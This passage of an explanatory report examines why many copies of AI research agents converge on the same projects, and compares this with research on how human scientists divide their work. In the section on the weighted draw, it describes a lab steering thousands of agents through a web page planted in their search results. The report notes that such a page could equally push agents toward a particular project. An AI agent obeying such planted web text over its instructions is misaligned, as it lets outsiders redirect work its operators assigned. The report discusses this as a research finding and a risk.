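| Share of next year's frequent keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The human papers in the first row are the starting papers, and those in the other rows are later papers that cite at least one starting paper. The AI ideas had lower breadth than the human papers in every field except mathematics, and they stayed closer to their starting papers in all 12 fields.

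More elaborate frameworks did not solve the problem. Agent Laboratory, which is prompted for ideas "unlike anything seen before", produced the ideas furthest from the starting papers (average distance 0.382) but had the lowest breadth of the five (0.541). Evidently, an instruction to be original can produce ideas that are far from the literature but still similar to one another.

The average distance between ideas was 0.572 when they came from different frameworks and 0.570 when they came from different models. Mixing either frameworks or models therefore closes about two fifths of the gap to human papers. A laboratory that runs models from several companies should expect less crowding than one that runs a single model, but more than among human researchers.

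The ideas differed from the starting papers mainly in method. About 90% contained a method the papers lacked, but only 10.5% contained a new research question. New questions were much more common in sociology and business than in engineering or the natural sciences. This fits the earlier evidence that models are better at designing research than at choosing what to study.

It is less clear how far this applies to the strongest agents. Four of the five models are small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, is larger but no longer among the leading models. It had the lowest breadth of the five, 0.518 against 0.585 for comparable human papers, so there is no sign that greater ability reduces crowding. However, its citation score was close to that of human papers, and its wide margins of error suggest a much smaller sample.

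Text similarity is also an imperfect measure of how alike two projects are. Two proposals can use nearly the same words but differ in the one detail that decides whether the experiment works. AI-written proposals share a prose style, which could bring them closer together on the map. Tang and Yang's design may also widen the gap. An idea based on five papers will tend to lie somewhere between them, so a collection of such ideas should be less spread out than the papers. A later paper that cites one of the five in passing may be about something else, which would make human research look more adventurous than it was.

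The other two measures deserve even less weight. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, came closest to human papers on keywords, covering 36.3% against their 39.1%. On IdeaTaste, too, an older Llama model matched the most human research, yet reviewers liked its proposals least. A paper's citation score correlates only weakly with its neighbours' scores, at 0.155. The breadth result is the most relevant to crowding, and the most credible because it appears with every model and every framework. But there is no simple way to convert a 7.5% lower average distance into a reduction in the number of projects.

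### A society of 936 agents

Tang and Yang's agents worked alone and only wrote down ideas. In a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, an online platform for research papers, agents carried out the research and could read one another's work. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace (Maier, 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*). People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics, and the agents wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude.

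Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research but introduced far fewer new concepts, though both claims need some qualification. Two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' papers with matched human preprints, without seeing who had written them. On a ten-point scale, the agents' papers scored about two points higher for experimental rigour, and the human papers scored 0.39 points higher for novelty. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

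The gap in new concepts was much wider in continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. This was the agents' largest topic, with 125 core studies, which Ahmad and colleagues compared with 166 human papers accepted at major conferences. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, and 76% offered a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 20% and 11% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies only diagnosed a fault in a test that the agents had built themselves.

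Conference reviewers select for novelty, so accepted papers are a high standard for comparison. The gap of 0.39 points against ordinary preprints is probably closer to the typical difference. People had also set the topics, so it is hard to tell how much of the concentration on continual learning was the agents' own choice.

A controlled trial in the same study gives better evidence about crowding. When agents could see each other's scores, they gathered around an early leader instead of exploring. Communication doesn't necessarily spread agents out, because a shared leaderboard gives them all the same reason to choose the same thing, much as the shared session code did.

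### Long runs that stay in one region

A single agent can also try the same approach over and over. Cai and colleagues call the region where this happens an *idea basin*. To find such basins, they had a language model describe what each submitted program does, which removed similarities that came only from coding style. The model then took the descriptions three at a time and judged which of two was more like the third, and an algorithm drew a map to fit these judgements. On five tasks, the map agreed with 85% of the judgements that the researchers had held back, compared with 56% for a rule based only on which run each program came from.

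On one programming task, the submissions from eight runs of the same agent formed five clusters. Each run mostly stayed in the region where it began, even though the agents regularly replaced their conversation history with a summary, which might have reduced the influence of early ideas.

These copies did not all choose the same approach, whereas the forty Claude instances all chose the same favourite number. Cai and colleagues suggest that runs differ most when a task is at the edge of a model's ability. They tested three models of different sizes on logic puzzles with 10 to 100,000 variables. Scores varied little when the puzzles were very easy or far too hard, and most when a model did about half as well as a standard solving program. Many copies may therefore pick the same project but work on it in different ways if it is hard, although varied puzzle scores are only indirect evidence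 of varied ideas.

### Choosing by a weighted draw

In the random draw that Averroes Labs tested, an agent splits its field into 5 to 10 options and lists two or three example projects under each. It weights each option by how much promising work the option contains, ignoring how crowded it seems. Then the agent runs a line of code that picks one option at random, with probability proportional to its weight. It repeats the process within the chosen option until it has a single question that it could test with a first experiment.

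Each round multiplies the spread, so an agent that draws three times from eight equally weighted options has an effective number of 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. Unequal weights reduce this number. With three options weighted 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, one round has an effective number of 2.9, and three rounds have 24. The random number generator is essential, because agents in the Averroes experiment that listed their options and then took their favourite were not clearly more spread out than agents with no help.

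The draw may give an agent a project it considers weaker. Averroes Labs could not measure the resulting loss, but an invented example gives an idea of its size. Suppose three projects are worth 10, 8 and 6, every agent knows these values, and a second agent on the same project adds nothing. The agents use the values as weights in the draw.

| Agents | All take the top project | Weighted draw | A coordinator assigns different projects |
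|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8.3 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 13.7 | 18 |
| 3 | 10 | 17.1 | 24 |

A lone agent loses 17% by using the draw, but two agents gain more than a third. The gain depends on having good alternatives. If the other two projects were worth only 1 each, two agents would produce 10.04 with the draw and 10 without it.

The essay *we can do better than argmax* applies similar reasoning to people who want to do good. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for picking the highest-value option.) If everyone joins the cause where one extra person seems likely to do the most good, too many people end up working on it, because each additional person adds less. This mistake is easier to make with agents, since a laboratory can start a thousand of them in an afternoon.

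The table also shows that assigning projects works better than the draw whenever one organisation controls all the agents. A laboratory can give each agent a different project, or use Thompson sampling once it has results to learn from. The draw is more useful for agents that belong to different organisations and can't see each other's plans.

Those agents would first have to hear about the method, so Averroes Labs wrote them a letter and posted it on the web. The lab tested about 50 versions of it by placing a link in the search results of some 5,300 agents looking for a research direction. The title mattered most. When it matched what the agents were searching for, 15 of 16 GPT-6 Astra agents carried out the draw, up from 4 of 20. Agents followed advice more often than orders, and OpenAI's agents often replied that a web page had no authority over their task. In 221 attempts, OpenAI's agents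 never opened the letter while reviewing literature.

These results are encouraging for the draw, but if the wording of one page can change how 15 of 16 agents choose their research, a page that promotes a particular project could lead a similar number to choose that project. A laboratory that wants its agents to use a draw should put the method in their instructions rather than hope that they find it.

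### Fresh starts, varied ideas and shared records

The best-tested remedy for an agent stuck in one basin is Microsoft's branching scheme, *fork-and-flush*, in which new agents take over the leader's files but not its conversation history. In one run on a task about packing puzzle pieces, three of four new branches barely moved on the map, but the fourth jumped 43 units with its first submission. A unit is the typical step between two submissions in an ordinary run, and no ordinary run had moved more than 4.4 units in one step after the first quarter of its budget. The branched run finished with a score of 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single runs.

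The size of that jump depends partly on the mapping method. With a second method, the jump was still larger than in ordinary runs, at 10.1 units against a maximum of 4.1. With one escape in four, the scheme needs several branches rather than a single fresh start.

Besides requiring more compute, fork-and-flush loses some continuity, because each new agent has to work out from the files alone what its predecessor was trying to do. This may hurt on problems that benefit from sustained work. For example, a single long run averaged 155 points on the code-breaking task, against 145 for fork-and-flush. The scheme also uses an automatic score to choose among the branches, so a laboratory cannot apply it directly to a project whose results need an expert's judgement.

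Another remedy is to have agents consider more varied ideas before they start. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) studied agents working on machine learning competitions. Better agents tended to have more varied ideas, and when the researchers changed the variety directly, more variety led to better results. Asking for variety is easy, but each extra approach uses up attempts that could have improved the first one. Variety is most likely to help when the first idea is often wrong and the agent is skilled enough to carry out the alternatives.

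Agents can also keep a shared record of what they have tried. Anthropic gave agents working in parallel on an alignment problem a shared forum and code store. Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, propose teams of agents that organise themselves without a central planner and share the state of their experiments, including failed directions. A shared record should prevent agents from repeating each other's dead ends, which a random draw cannot do. But reading it takes every agent tokens and time, and one mistaken entry could put the whole team off a good direction. Given the result of the trial with shared scores, a cautious design would show agents which projects others have taken and what has failed, but hide the current ranking while they choose.

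### When overlap is useful

Some overlap is useful because an attempt at a good project can fail by bad luck, so a second attempt may be worth more than a first attempt at something else. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of success, project A is worth 10 and project B is worth 4. A second agent on A matters only if the first one fails, so it adds 0.7 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.1 on average. On B, it would add 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. A third agent on A would add about 1.5, which is still more than it would add on B, but a fourth would add only about 1.0 and so would add more on B.

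Accepting some overlap can also save time. In *Import AI 475*, Clark (2026) summarised Toby Ord's analysis of *swarms*, groups of agents that work together on one task. A swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each agent therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the swarm could in theory finish in half the time. Having ten times as many agents was equivalent to giving one agent only three to five times as many tokens. Economists call this loss "stepping on toes". A laboratory may accept it to get results sooner, as OpenAI presumably did when it put thousands of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem.

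Some overlap between agents is deliberate, because replication means repeating earlier work. In the society of 936 agents, one agent acting as a guest editor turned 276 criticisms from reviewers into programs and ran them on the studies' own data. Checks of major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and checks of minor ones did so in 24 of 120. A field where checks overturn conclusions that often would gain a lot from having some agents repeat the work of others, even if it covered fewer new projects.

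Copies tend to make the same mistakes, which limits their value as replicators. Maier noted that many agents in the society ran on the same model families and shared blind spots. If ten copies misread a result in the same way, their agreement adds little to the first copy's opinion. A laboratory learns more from a replication that uses a different model or method, or that runs the code instead of only reading the paper. Accidental overlap seldom has these features. The agents usually don't know they are working on the same question, so nobody compares their answers, and the laboratory pays for a replication without learning whether the result was replicated.

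## How human scientists choose problems

Most academic scientists choose their own projects, and nobody makes sure they choose different ones. They still spread out across problems more than copies of one AI model do, partly because they have different training and equipment. Philosophers of science have pointed to another reason: a scientist who joins a crowded project has to share the credit.

### How credit spreads scientists out

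In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined a group of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-rays or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work. If each chemist picks the more promising method, they all use X-rays, and nobody finds the structure if X-rays fail.

Now suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the winner. A chemist's chance of the prize is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. In one version of the model, a method with n workers succeeds with probability:

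p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is a method's chance of success with unlimited workers, and k sets how quickly the chance approaches p as workers are added. Kitcher also assumed that at most one method works, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances.

With 30 chemists, p at 60% for X-rays and 30% for model-building, and k at 0.5, each chemist has a 2% chance of the prize if all 30 use X-rays. The first to switch to model-building has about a 12% chance, because one person can make some progress alone and has nobody to share with. Others follow until 20 chemists use X-rays and 10 build models, at which point everyone has about a 3% chance and nobody gains by switching.

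| | X-rays | Model-building | Chance that someone finds the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the better method | 30 | 0 | 60.0% |
| Everyone competes for the prize | 20 | 10 | 89.8% |
| Best split for the community | 16 | 14 | 90.0% |

Competition for the prize does almost as well as the best possible split, even though no chemist is trying to help the community.

The mechanism can fail if a method needs a critical mass of workers. Suppose model-building needs ten people to reach its full 30% chance of success, and the first few achieve very little. Under Kitcher's formula for such cases, a chemist who switches alone has less than a 1% chance of the prize, so everyone stays with X-rays. If a laboratory head switches and brings three students, each of the four has a 2.6% chance, which is better than staying. Kitcher concluded that a community may be more flexible if some of its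 members can move others between methods.

The chemists in the model know the probabilities, which real scientists do not. Kitcher replied that scientists often have a rough sense that too many people are using a method, and that the model only makes this sense precise.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, applied similar reasoning to the priority rule, which gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to the first person to make it. Strevens argued that this rule allocates effort well when a second discovery of the same thing would add little. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objected that this assumes the first result is right. If the first result may be wrong, repeating the work is useful, but the priority rule gives the second team little credit. Assuming that first results are right would have been unsafe in the society of 936 agents, where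 checks often overturned a study's main conclusion.

A further objection is that some scientists may not have the fair chance at credit that Kitcher's model requires. Rubin and Schneider (2020) argued in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that who gets credit for a discovery depends on how news of it spreads, which can put some scientists at a disadvantage. Scientists who expect to lose out would then have less reason to try an unpopular method.

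### When slower communication helps

Credit can keep scientists from all choosing the same approach. The philosopher Kevin Zollman argued in 2007 and 2010 that slow communication can too, and that a scientific community may reach the truth more often if its members see less of each other's work.

Zollman's model is a bandit problem with several players. Suppose ten doctors have an old treatment that succeeds 50% of the time and a new one that succeeds 50.1% of the time, but they don't know whether the new one is slightly better or worse. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the treatment they think is better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the doctors they are in contact with. If all the doctors give up on the new treatment, nobody produces more data on it, so the mistake becomes permanent.

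When every doctor sees all the results, one unlucky run can lead them all to abandon a new treatment at once. A few are likely to keep testing it if the doctors are arranged in a ring and each sees only two neighbours' results. Doctors in the ring take longer to agree but are more often right.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations with many other settings, running each at least 10,000 times. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original 50.1%, doctors in a ring always chose correctly, while fully connected doctors did so 99.1% of the time and took an average of 20 rounds, compared with 1,977 in the ring.

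Slower communication therefore helps only when there are few researchers, little data per round and a very small difference between the options. Hiding data seems least sensible in those cases, because data is already scarce. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better remedies that still let everyone use all the data, such as having some researchers keep testing the less popular option, or requiring more evidence before anyone rejects it.

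The best-known historical example, the case of stomach ulcers, is also in doubt. *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), a university lecture, explains how Zollman used it. In 1954, the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 people, but his method could not detect the relevant kind. On the usual account, his result spread quickly and led doctors to abandon the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the theory in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize.

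In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) used text analysis to study the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's paper. They found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial theory. Treatments that reduced stomach acid seemed to work, and earlier researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria and obtained results that others could not repeat. Radomski and colleagues doubt that it will be easy to find a better historical example of fast communication doing harm.

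Experiments give Zollman's idea more support. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists looked for better statistical models. Groups whose networks spread information less efficiently consistently found better solutions. This is compatible with the simulations because the tasks differ. Zollman's doctors choose between two treatments and need enough data to tell them apart, while the data scientists searched a very large set of possible models, where copying the current leader stops people from looking elsewhere. In the trial with research agents, seeing each other's scores also led agents to gather around an early leader.

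A laboratory can use this difference when deciding what its agents should share. If a thousand agents are comparing two training methods on cheap tests, they should pool their data, since so many results will soon correct a run of bad luck. If they are looking for a new method, it is better to keep some groups apart for a while. Smaldino and colleagues argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that many ways of delaying agreement improve a group's final solution, but all take time. Separation is therefore less attractive when the laboratory needs an answer quickly.

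Scientists can also disagree because they have different standards for a good theory. The recent paper *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity?* found, using a model, that moderate differences in these standards can lead a community to better results under certain conditions. Copies of one AI model probably differ less in their standards than human scientists do, though a laboratory could instruct them to value different things.

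### How often biomedical researchers take risks

The models show how scientists might spread out, but not how much they do. The most detailed evidence comes from biomedical chemistry. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013 preprint, published in 2015), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans analysed about 6.5 million abstracts from a database of medical research. They counted two chemicals as linked when an abstract's index terms included both. They could then tell whether each later paper repeated known links, connected known chemicals for the first time or introduced a new chemical.

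From 1983 to 2008, 85.8% of the links in new papers repeated earlier ones. Another 12.4% connected known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a new chemical. These shares hardly changed, although the number of possible new links for every known one grew from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Most of these possible links are probably worthless, but Foster and colleagues doubt that this explains why the shares stayed stable.

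Papers with new links or chemicals received more citations on average. Foster and colleagues calculated how often such projects would have to succeed to earn as many citations, on average, as safe ones.

| Type of project | Average citations if published | Success rate needed, relative to a safe project |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats known links only | 8.38 | 100% |
| Adds a new link between known chemicals | 11.00 | 76% |
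| Adds a new chemical | 12.90 | 65% |

If safe projects succeed 80% of the time, for example, those with a new link must succeed 61% of the time to earn as many citations on average, and those with a new chemical 52%. Foster and colleagues think risky projects succeed less often than this, so a scientist who wants citations should choose safe ones. But their data contain only published papers, so they could not measure failure rates, and their conclusion that the rewards don't make up for the risk depends on a plausible guess.

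They also looked at winners of 137 scientific prizes, whose papers contained more new links and chemicals than usual. They suggest that scientists take as many risks as they do because they hope for exceptional recognition. That may be true, but the comparison leaves out scientists who took similar risks and failed, so it does not show that taking such risks is a good choice.

Another limitation of the method is that a paper overturning the accepted view of how insulin affects glucose would count as repeating a known link. The 85.8% figure therefore overstates how conservative the research is, although this would not obviously explain why the share stayed level for 25 years.

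In *Choosing Experiments to Accelerate Discovery* (2015), Rzhetsky, Evans and two co-authors estimated how much this caution slows discovery. They inferred from published papers how researchers typically choose which chemicals to study together, then compared this strategy with thousands of simulated alternatives. Researchers concentrated on molecules already known to be important, and did so more over time. This worked well when little was known, but once a field was mature, riskier strategies mapped the network of links between chemicals with fewer experiments, especially if scientists also published their failures. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* covers both this paper and the first study.

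This is good evidence that individual choices can add up to an inefficient search. But the simulations measure only how quickly a community finds links, and some links are more useful than others. Ten studies of a molecule involved in many cancers may be more useful than ten links between obscure compounds, so some of the apparent inefficiency may be good judgement.

Other studies suggest that familiarity also affects which problems scientists choose. He and Zhang (2009), in *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, traced three decades of discoveries about interactions between yeast genes and proteins. They found that biologists preferred familiar subjects to new ones, which slowed innovation. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* reported that scientists combine only a small share of the known facts about compounds, genes and diseases.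 They combined facts faster when the papers reporting them were already close together in the citation network. Scientists may not know about facts from more distant papers, but the study could not rule out that they had tried the unreported combinations and found nothing.

### What happens when a star scientist dies

Established scientists can also influence which problems others choose. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research. It compared 3,076 small subfields in which they had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive. Before the deaths, the number of papers followed the same trend in both groups.

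Afterwards, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison group. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Within five years, this increase made up for the decline among collaborators.

Much of the new work was influential. Among papers by non-collaborators, the number in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom three quarters by citations hardly changed. Many of the additional authors came from other fields. They worked on central questions in the subfield, but drew on different literature and seldom built on the star's papers.

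Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their power over grants and journals to keep outsiders away. Fewer than 1% of the stars sat on a grant review panel of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. The economists think outsiders were mostly reluctant to challenge a leading figure, since the increase after a star's death was largest where the star had been especially accomplished. Gatekeeping seems to have mattered more after the death, since fewer outsiders entered when the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or journals.

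Azoulay and colleagues concluded in an earlier version of their paper that star scientists tend to hold on to their position a little too long. The comparison with similar subfields is convincing evidence that the stars' deaths caused outsiders to enter. It is less clear that science as a whole gained, because the newcomers would presumably have worked on something else, and the study doesn't measure what other fields lost. The increase in total papers was also only about 5% and could be due to chance. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the results to fields organised differently, such as pure mathematics or particle physics.

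### Which causes apply to research agents

A junior scientist who spends three years on a failed project may not get another job. Research agents have no careers, so a failed project uses up only some compute and reviewing time. A laboratory that runs many projects with agents and needs one excellent result can therefore accept failure rates that would be unreasonable for one person.

Caution can also arise without career pressure. In Kirgis and colleagues' case studies, AI agents gave up their most ambitious goals within a day, even though they had plenty of budget left. Training may be one reason. If developers reward agents for completing tasks, the agents could learn to prefer tasks they can complete, much as young scientists learn to prefer projects they can publish.

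Unlike people, agents also don't compete with each other for credit, which makes matters worse. Without a prize to share, they resemble Kitcher's first group of chemists, who all choose the better method. The forty Claude instances that picked the same programme of work behaved this way. A laboratory could imitate the prize's effect by dividing each project's expected value by the number of agents already working on it. If it controls all the agents, it can also move a thousand at once to a method that needs a critical mass. A laboratory has much of the power that Kitcher's imagined "philosopher-monarch" has over scientists, but it lacks the monarch's perfect judgement about which theories are promising.

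The companies that own the agents do compete for credit. OpenAI started its work on the Millennium problems after hearing that someone else had solved two of them. The priority rule gives a company good reason to hurry in such a case. Romero's objection applies here too, because a company gets little publicity for repeating a competitor's result.

A yeast biologist might need years to retrain as a materials scientist, but an AI agent can switch between the two fields from one task to the next with little retraining. This should make it easier to explore neglected subjects and combine distant facts. So far the evidence is discouraging, because the agents in Tang and Yang's study stayed closer to their starting papers than human researchers did. Since retraining can't explain this result, it probably has more to do with the papers in the prompt, which a laboratory can change.

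The difficulty of retraining also has a benefit, because it keeps scientists from all rushing into the field with the latest success. Most chemists cannot switch to fluid dynamics when there is a breakthrough there. AI agents can change fields easily, so a laboratory may need rules that keep some of them on less fashionable projects.

Gatekeepers affect agents indirectly, through the literature. An agent has no reputation to lose by contradicting a famous scientist, so the reluctance that Azoulay and colleagues describe should not apply in the same way. But an agent that starts with a subfield's most-cited papers will learn the subfield largely from its stars and their collaborators, whereas the outsiders who entered after a star's death drew on other literature. A laboratory could start some agents from another field's literature and compare their proposals with those of agents that start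 from the usual papers. It could also remove author names and citation counts from the papers to test whether agents defer to them.

Scientists' careers also affect the literature that models learn from. Scientists need to publish, and most failed projects are missing from their papers, so a model can learn which projects scientists considered publishable without learning which risky ones they tried and abandoned. A shared record of agents' own failures would correct part of this if it included the reason each attempt failed.

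AI agents can also face the same incentives as human scientists if their proposals are scored in the same way. If a company asks the same reviewers to judge agents' ideas, or trains an AI judge to imitate them, the agents will have to satisfy the preferences that made human scientists cautious.

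## Why research moves towards what is easy to measure

People tend to work where they can show progress, so measurement influences research even before reviewers score a proposal. Economists have traced part of this tendency to how employers reward work and part to the data that researchers already have. AI agents are another cause, because developers can most easily train them on problems whose answers a computer can check.

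### Rewarding one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected the plan to make teachers work harder, but critics, who preferred a fixed wage, expected teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover. The model shows that the critics can be right even if the test is accurate and teachers respond strongly to pay.

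In the model, teachers enjoy some of their work and so do a certain amount of both tasks without a bonus. If they don't mind uncertain pay, the best bonus for each extra hour of measured work is:

best bonus = B₁ − sB₂

B₁ is what an extra hour on basic skills is worth to the school, and B₂ is what an extra hour on creative thinking is worth. For every hour the teacher adds to basic skills, creative thinking loses s hours.

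Suppose that without a bonus a teacher spends 20 hours a week on each task, and that B₁ is $12 and s is 0.5. Each 75 cents added to the bonus then leads the teacher to spend one more hour on basic skills.

| Value of an hour on creative thinking | Best bonus | Hours on basic skills | Hours on creative thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12 | 36 | 12 |
| $12 | $6 | 28 | 16 |
| $24 | $0 | 20 | 20 |
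| $36 | −$6 | 12 | 24 |

In the last row, the school would ideally charge the teacher for raising test scores. But the teacher could avoid the charge by lowering scores on purpose, so in practice the school would pay no bonus.

Now suppose an hour of creative thinking is worth $24, but the school ignores this and pays the full $12 bonus. The teacher adds 16 hours on basic skills, worth $192, and drops eight hours of creative thinking, also worth $192. The school gains nothing, and the teacher works eight more hours a week. Time on the tested subject rises by 80%, though, so the scores will presumably look much better.

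A more accurate test does not solve this problem. The full formula divides B₁ − sB₂ by a number that grows with the test's random error and the teacher's dislike of risk. Reducing the error makes any bonus larger, but it doesn't change whether a bonus is a good idea, which depends on s. If teaching basic skills makes creative thinking easier to teach, s is negative and a bonus for basic skills increases both.

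Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered a job that is worthless without its unmeasured part, such as a home renovation that needs care but where only speed is measured. If the contractor can shift effort freely between the two, the best contract has no bonus for speed.

Their remedy is to put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the other tasks in a separate job. A laboratory could similarly run some agents on benchmarks and others on questions without a score. A manager would still have to divide the budget between the two groups, and if that manager is judged mainly on measured results, they will have an incentive to favour the agents working on benchmarks.

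Agents earn no wages, but their training rewards play a similar role, and the problem may be worse for them. In the model, a fixed wage works because teachers do some unmeasured work anyway. An agent trained mostly on scored tasks may do unmeasured work badly even when none of its work is being scored, in which case removing the score would not be enough.

### Searching where there is already light

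The *streetlight effect* is named after a parable about someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* that accurate data can cause this effect even among researchers who reason perfectly well.

In one of their numerical cases, five researchers choose among five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. The researchers each choose a project, learn the value of every project that anyone chose, and choose again. Researchers on the same project each get its full value.

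Suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. A researcher who chooses it twice gets 12. One who explores an unknown project first, while the others choose the known one, gets 3.6 on average in the first round and 7.8 in the second, or 11.4 in total. So nobody explores, although all five researchers would benefit if somebody found a project worth 15. The last row of the table shows the same case with a coordinator.

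| | Average total per researcher |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows any project's value | 14.6 |
| Everyone knows one project is worth 6 and chooses freely | 12.0 |
| Everyone knows this, and a coordinator sends four of the five to explore | 15.4 |

The data are useful to a group that coordinates, but they do harm in the middle row because each researcher leaves exploration to others. As with crowding, a laboratory can avoid this loss by assigning projects to its agents.

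Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model on 180 people, mostly students, in December 2024. Groups of five looked for gems hidden behind five mountains. Each mountain had a 60% chance of hiding a topaz, 20% a ruby and 20% a diamond. The gems were worth, for example, 1, 6 and 11 respectively. Players chose twice per round and saw all the gems from the first choice before making the second. Of the 720 rounds, 240 began with no information, 240 with one ruby revealed, 120 with a topaz and 120 with a diamond.

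Showing a ruby lowered group earnings by about 5% compared with showing nothing. It also reduced the share of hidden mountains that groups explored by 38.6 percentage points and, in rounds that contained a diamond, cut the chance of finding one by 56%. Showing a topaz made no significant difference, and showing a diamond raised earnings substantially.

Competition reduced the effect, much as having to share a prize leads Kitcher's chemists to spread out. When only three players could be paid for the same mountain, showing a ruby no longer lowered earnings, though it still reduced exploration. When only one player could be paid, the effect disappeared.

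Data therefore help when they reveal the best option, and do little harm when they reveal a poor one. They do harm when they reveal an option good enough to tempt each researcher to settle for it, but not good enough that the group should stop looking. The harm also depends on how common excellent projects are. If they are very rare, settling for the known option is sensible, and if they are common, people will explore anyway. Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend data that cover a whole field, like the map of the human genome, over data on a few promising spots.

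They also looked for the effect in research on the genetic causes of disease. In 1982, researchers linked Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, to a moderately promising gene, and much of the later work focused on that gene. Researchers found the real cause, a different gene, only in 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a bowel disorder, produced only weak leads, so researchers kept searching broadly and found the cause in 1991.

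In a study of 5,519 diseases, those for which researchers had found a medium-value gene by 2000 were 11 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough than those with only low-value genes, and breakthroughs took 1.7 years longer. The paper's summary gives larger figures, 16 points and 2.8 years. Some diseases with a medium-value gene may have no better gene to find, but the delay also appears among diseases where researchers eventually found a better one.

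To test whether the link was causal, the economists used the fact that scientists tend to study a human gene earlier if mice have a version of it. Diseases for which more of these genes are of medium value also had fewer and later breakthroughs, which makes the explanation more convincing. A remaining weakness is that a gene's value comes from a score that rises with the number of sources supporting it, so the score partly measures how much attention the gene has received.

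### Training agents on checkable problems

Developers train agents partly by letting them attempt a problem many times, scoring each attempt and adjusting the model so that successful steps become more likely. A computer can score thousands of attempts at a programming task or a formal proof overnight. Scoring each attempt to explain why a war began takes a historian's time, and historians may disagree.

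Agents therefore tend to become best at problems with checkable answers, and a laboratory has good reason to use them there. Suppose a success is worth 1 on a checkable problem and 3 on a problem that needs expert judgement. If agents succeed 60% of the time on the first kind and 10% on the second, an attempt is worth 0.6 on average on a checkable problem and 0.3 on the other kind. The laboratory chooses the checkable problems and trains the agents further on the results. A year later the success rates are 80% and 12%, so the average values are 0.8 and 0.36, and the case for checkable problems looks stronger. Each decision is sensible given what the agents can do at the time, but the laboratory never learns what the same training effort would have achieved on the other problems. Alignment research contains both kinds of problem, so it could shift towards the checkable ones in the same way.

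This cycle could weaken if the best checkable problems run out, which would lower the value of another attempt, or if skills carry over from checkable problems to uncheckable ones. There is some sign of such carry-over in SnyderBench, where the 2026 models were much better than older ones at designing political science studies, a task with no automatic checker.

The evidence for the full cycle is indirect. OpenAI's choice of mathematics fits it, as does the faster progress of AI systems in fields where experiments can quickly correct them. But nobody seems to have followed a group of agents from training to assignment and back to training.

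### AI use in 41.3 million papers

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) is the largest study of how AI has affected the range of scientific topics. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It leaves out computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI instead of using it.

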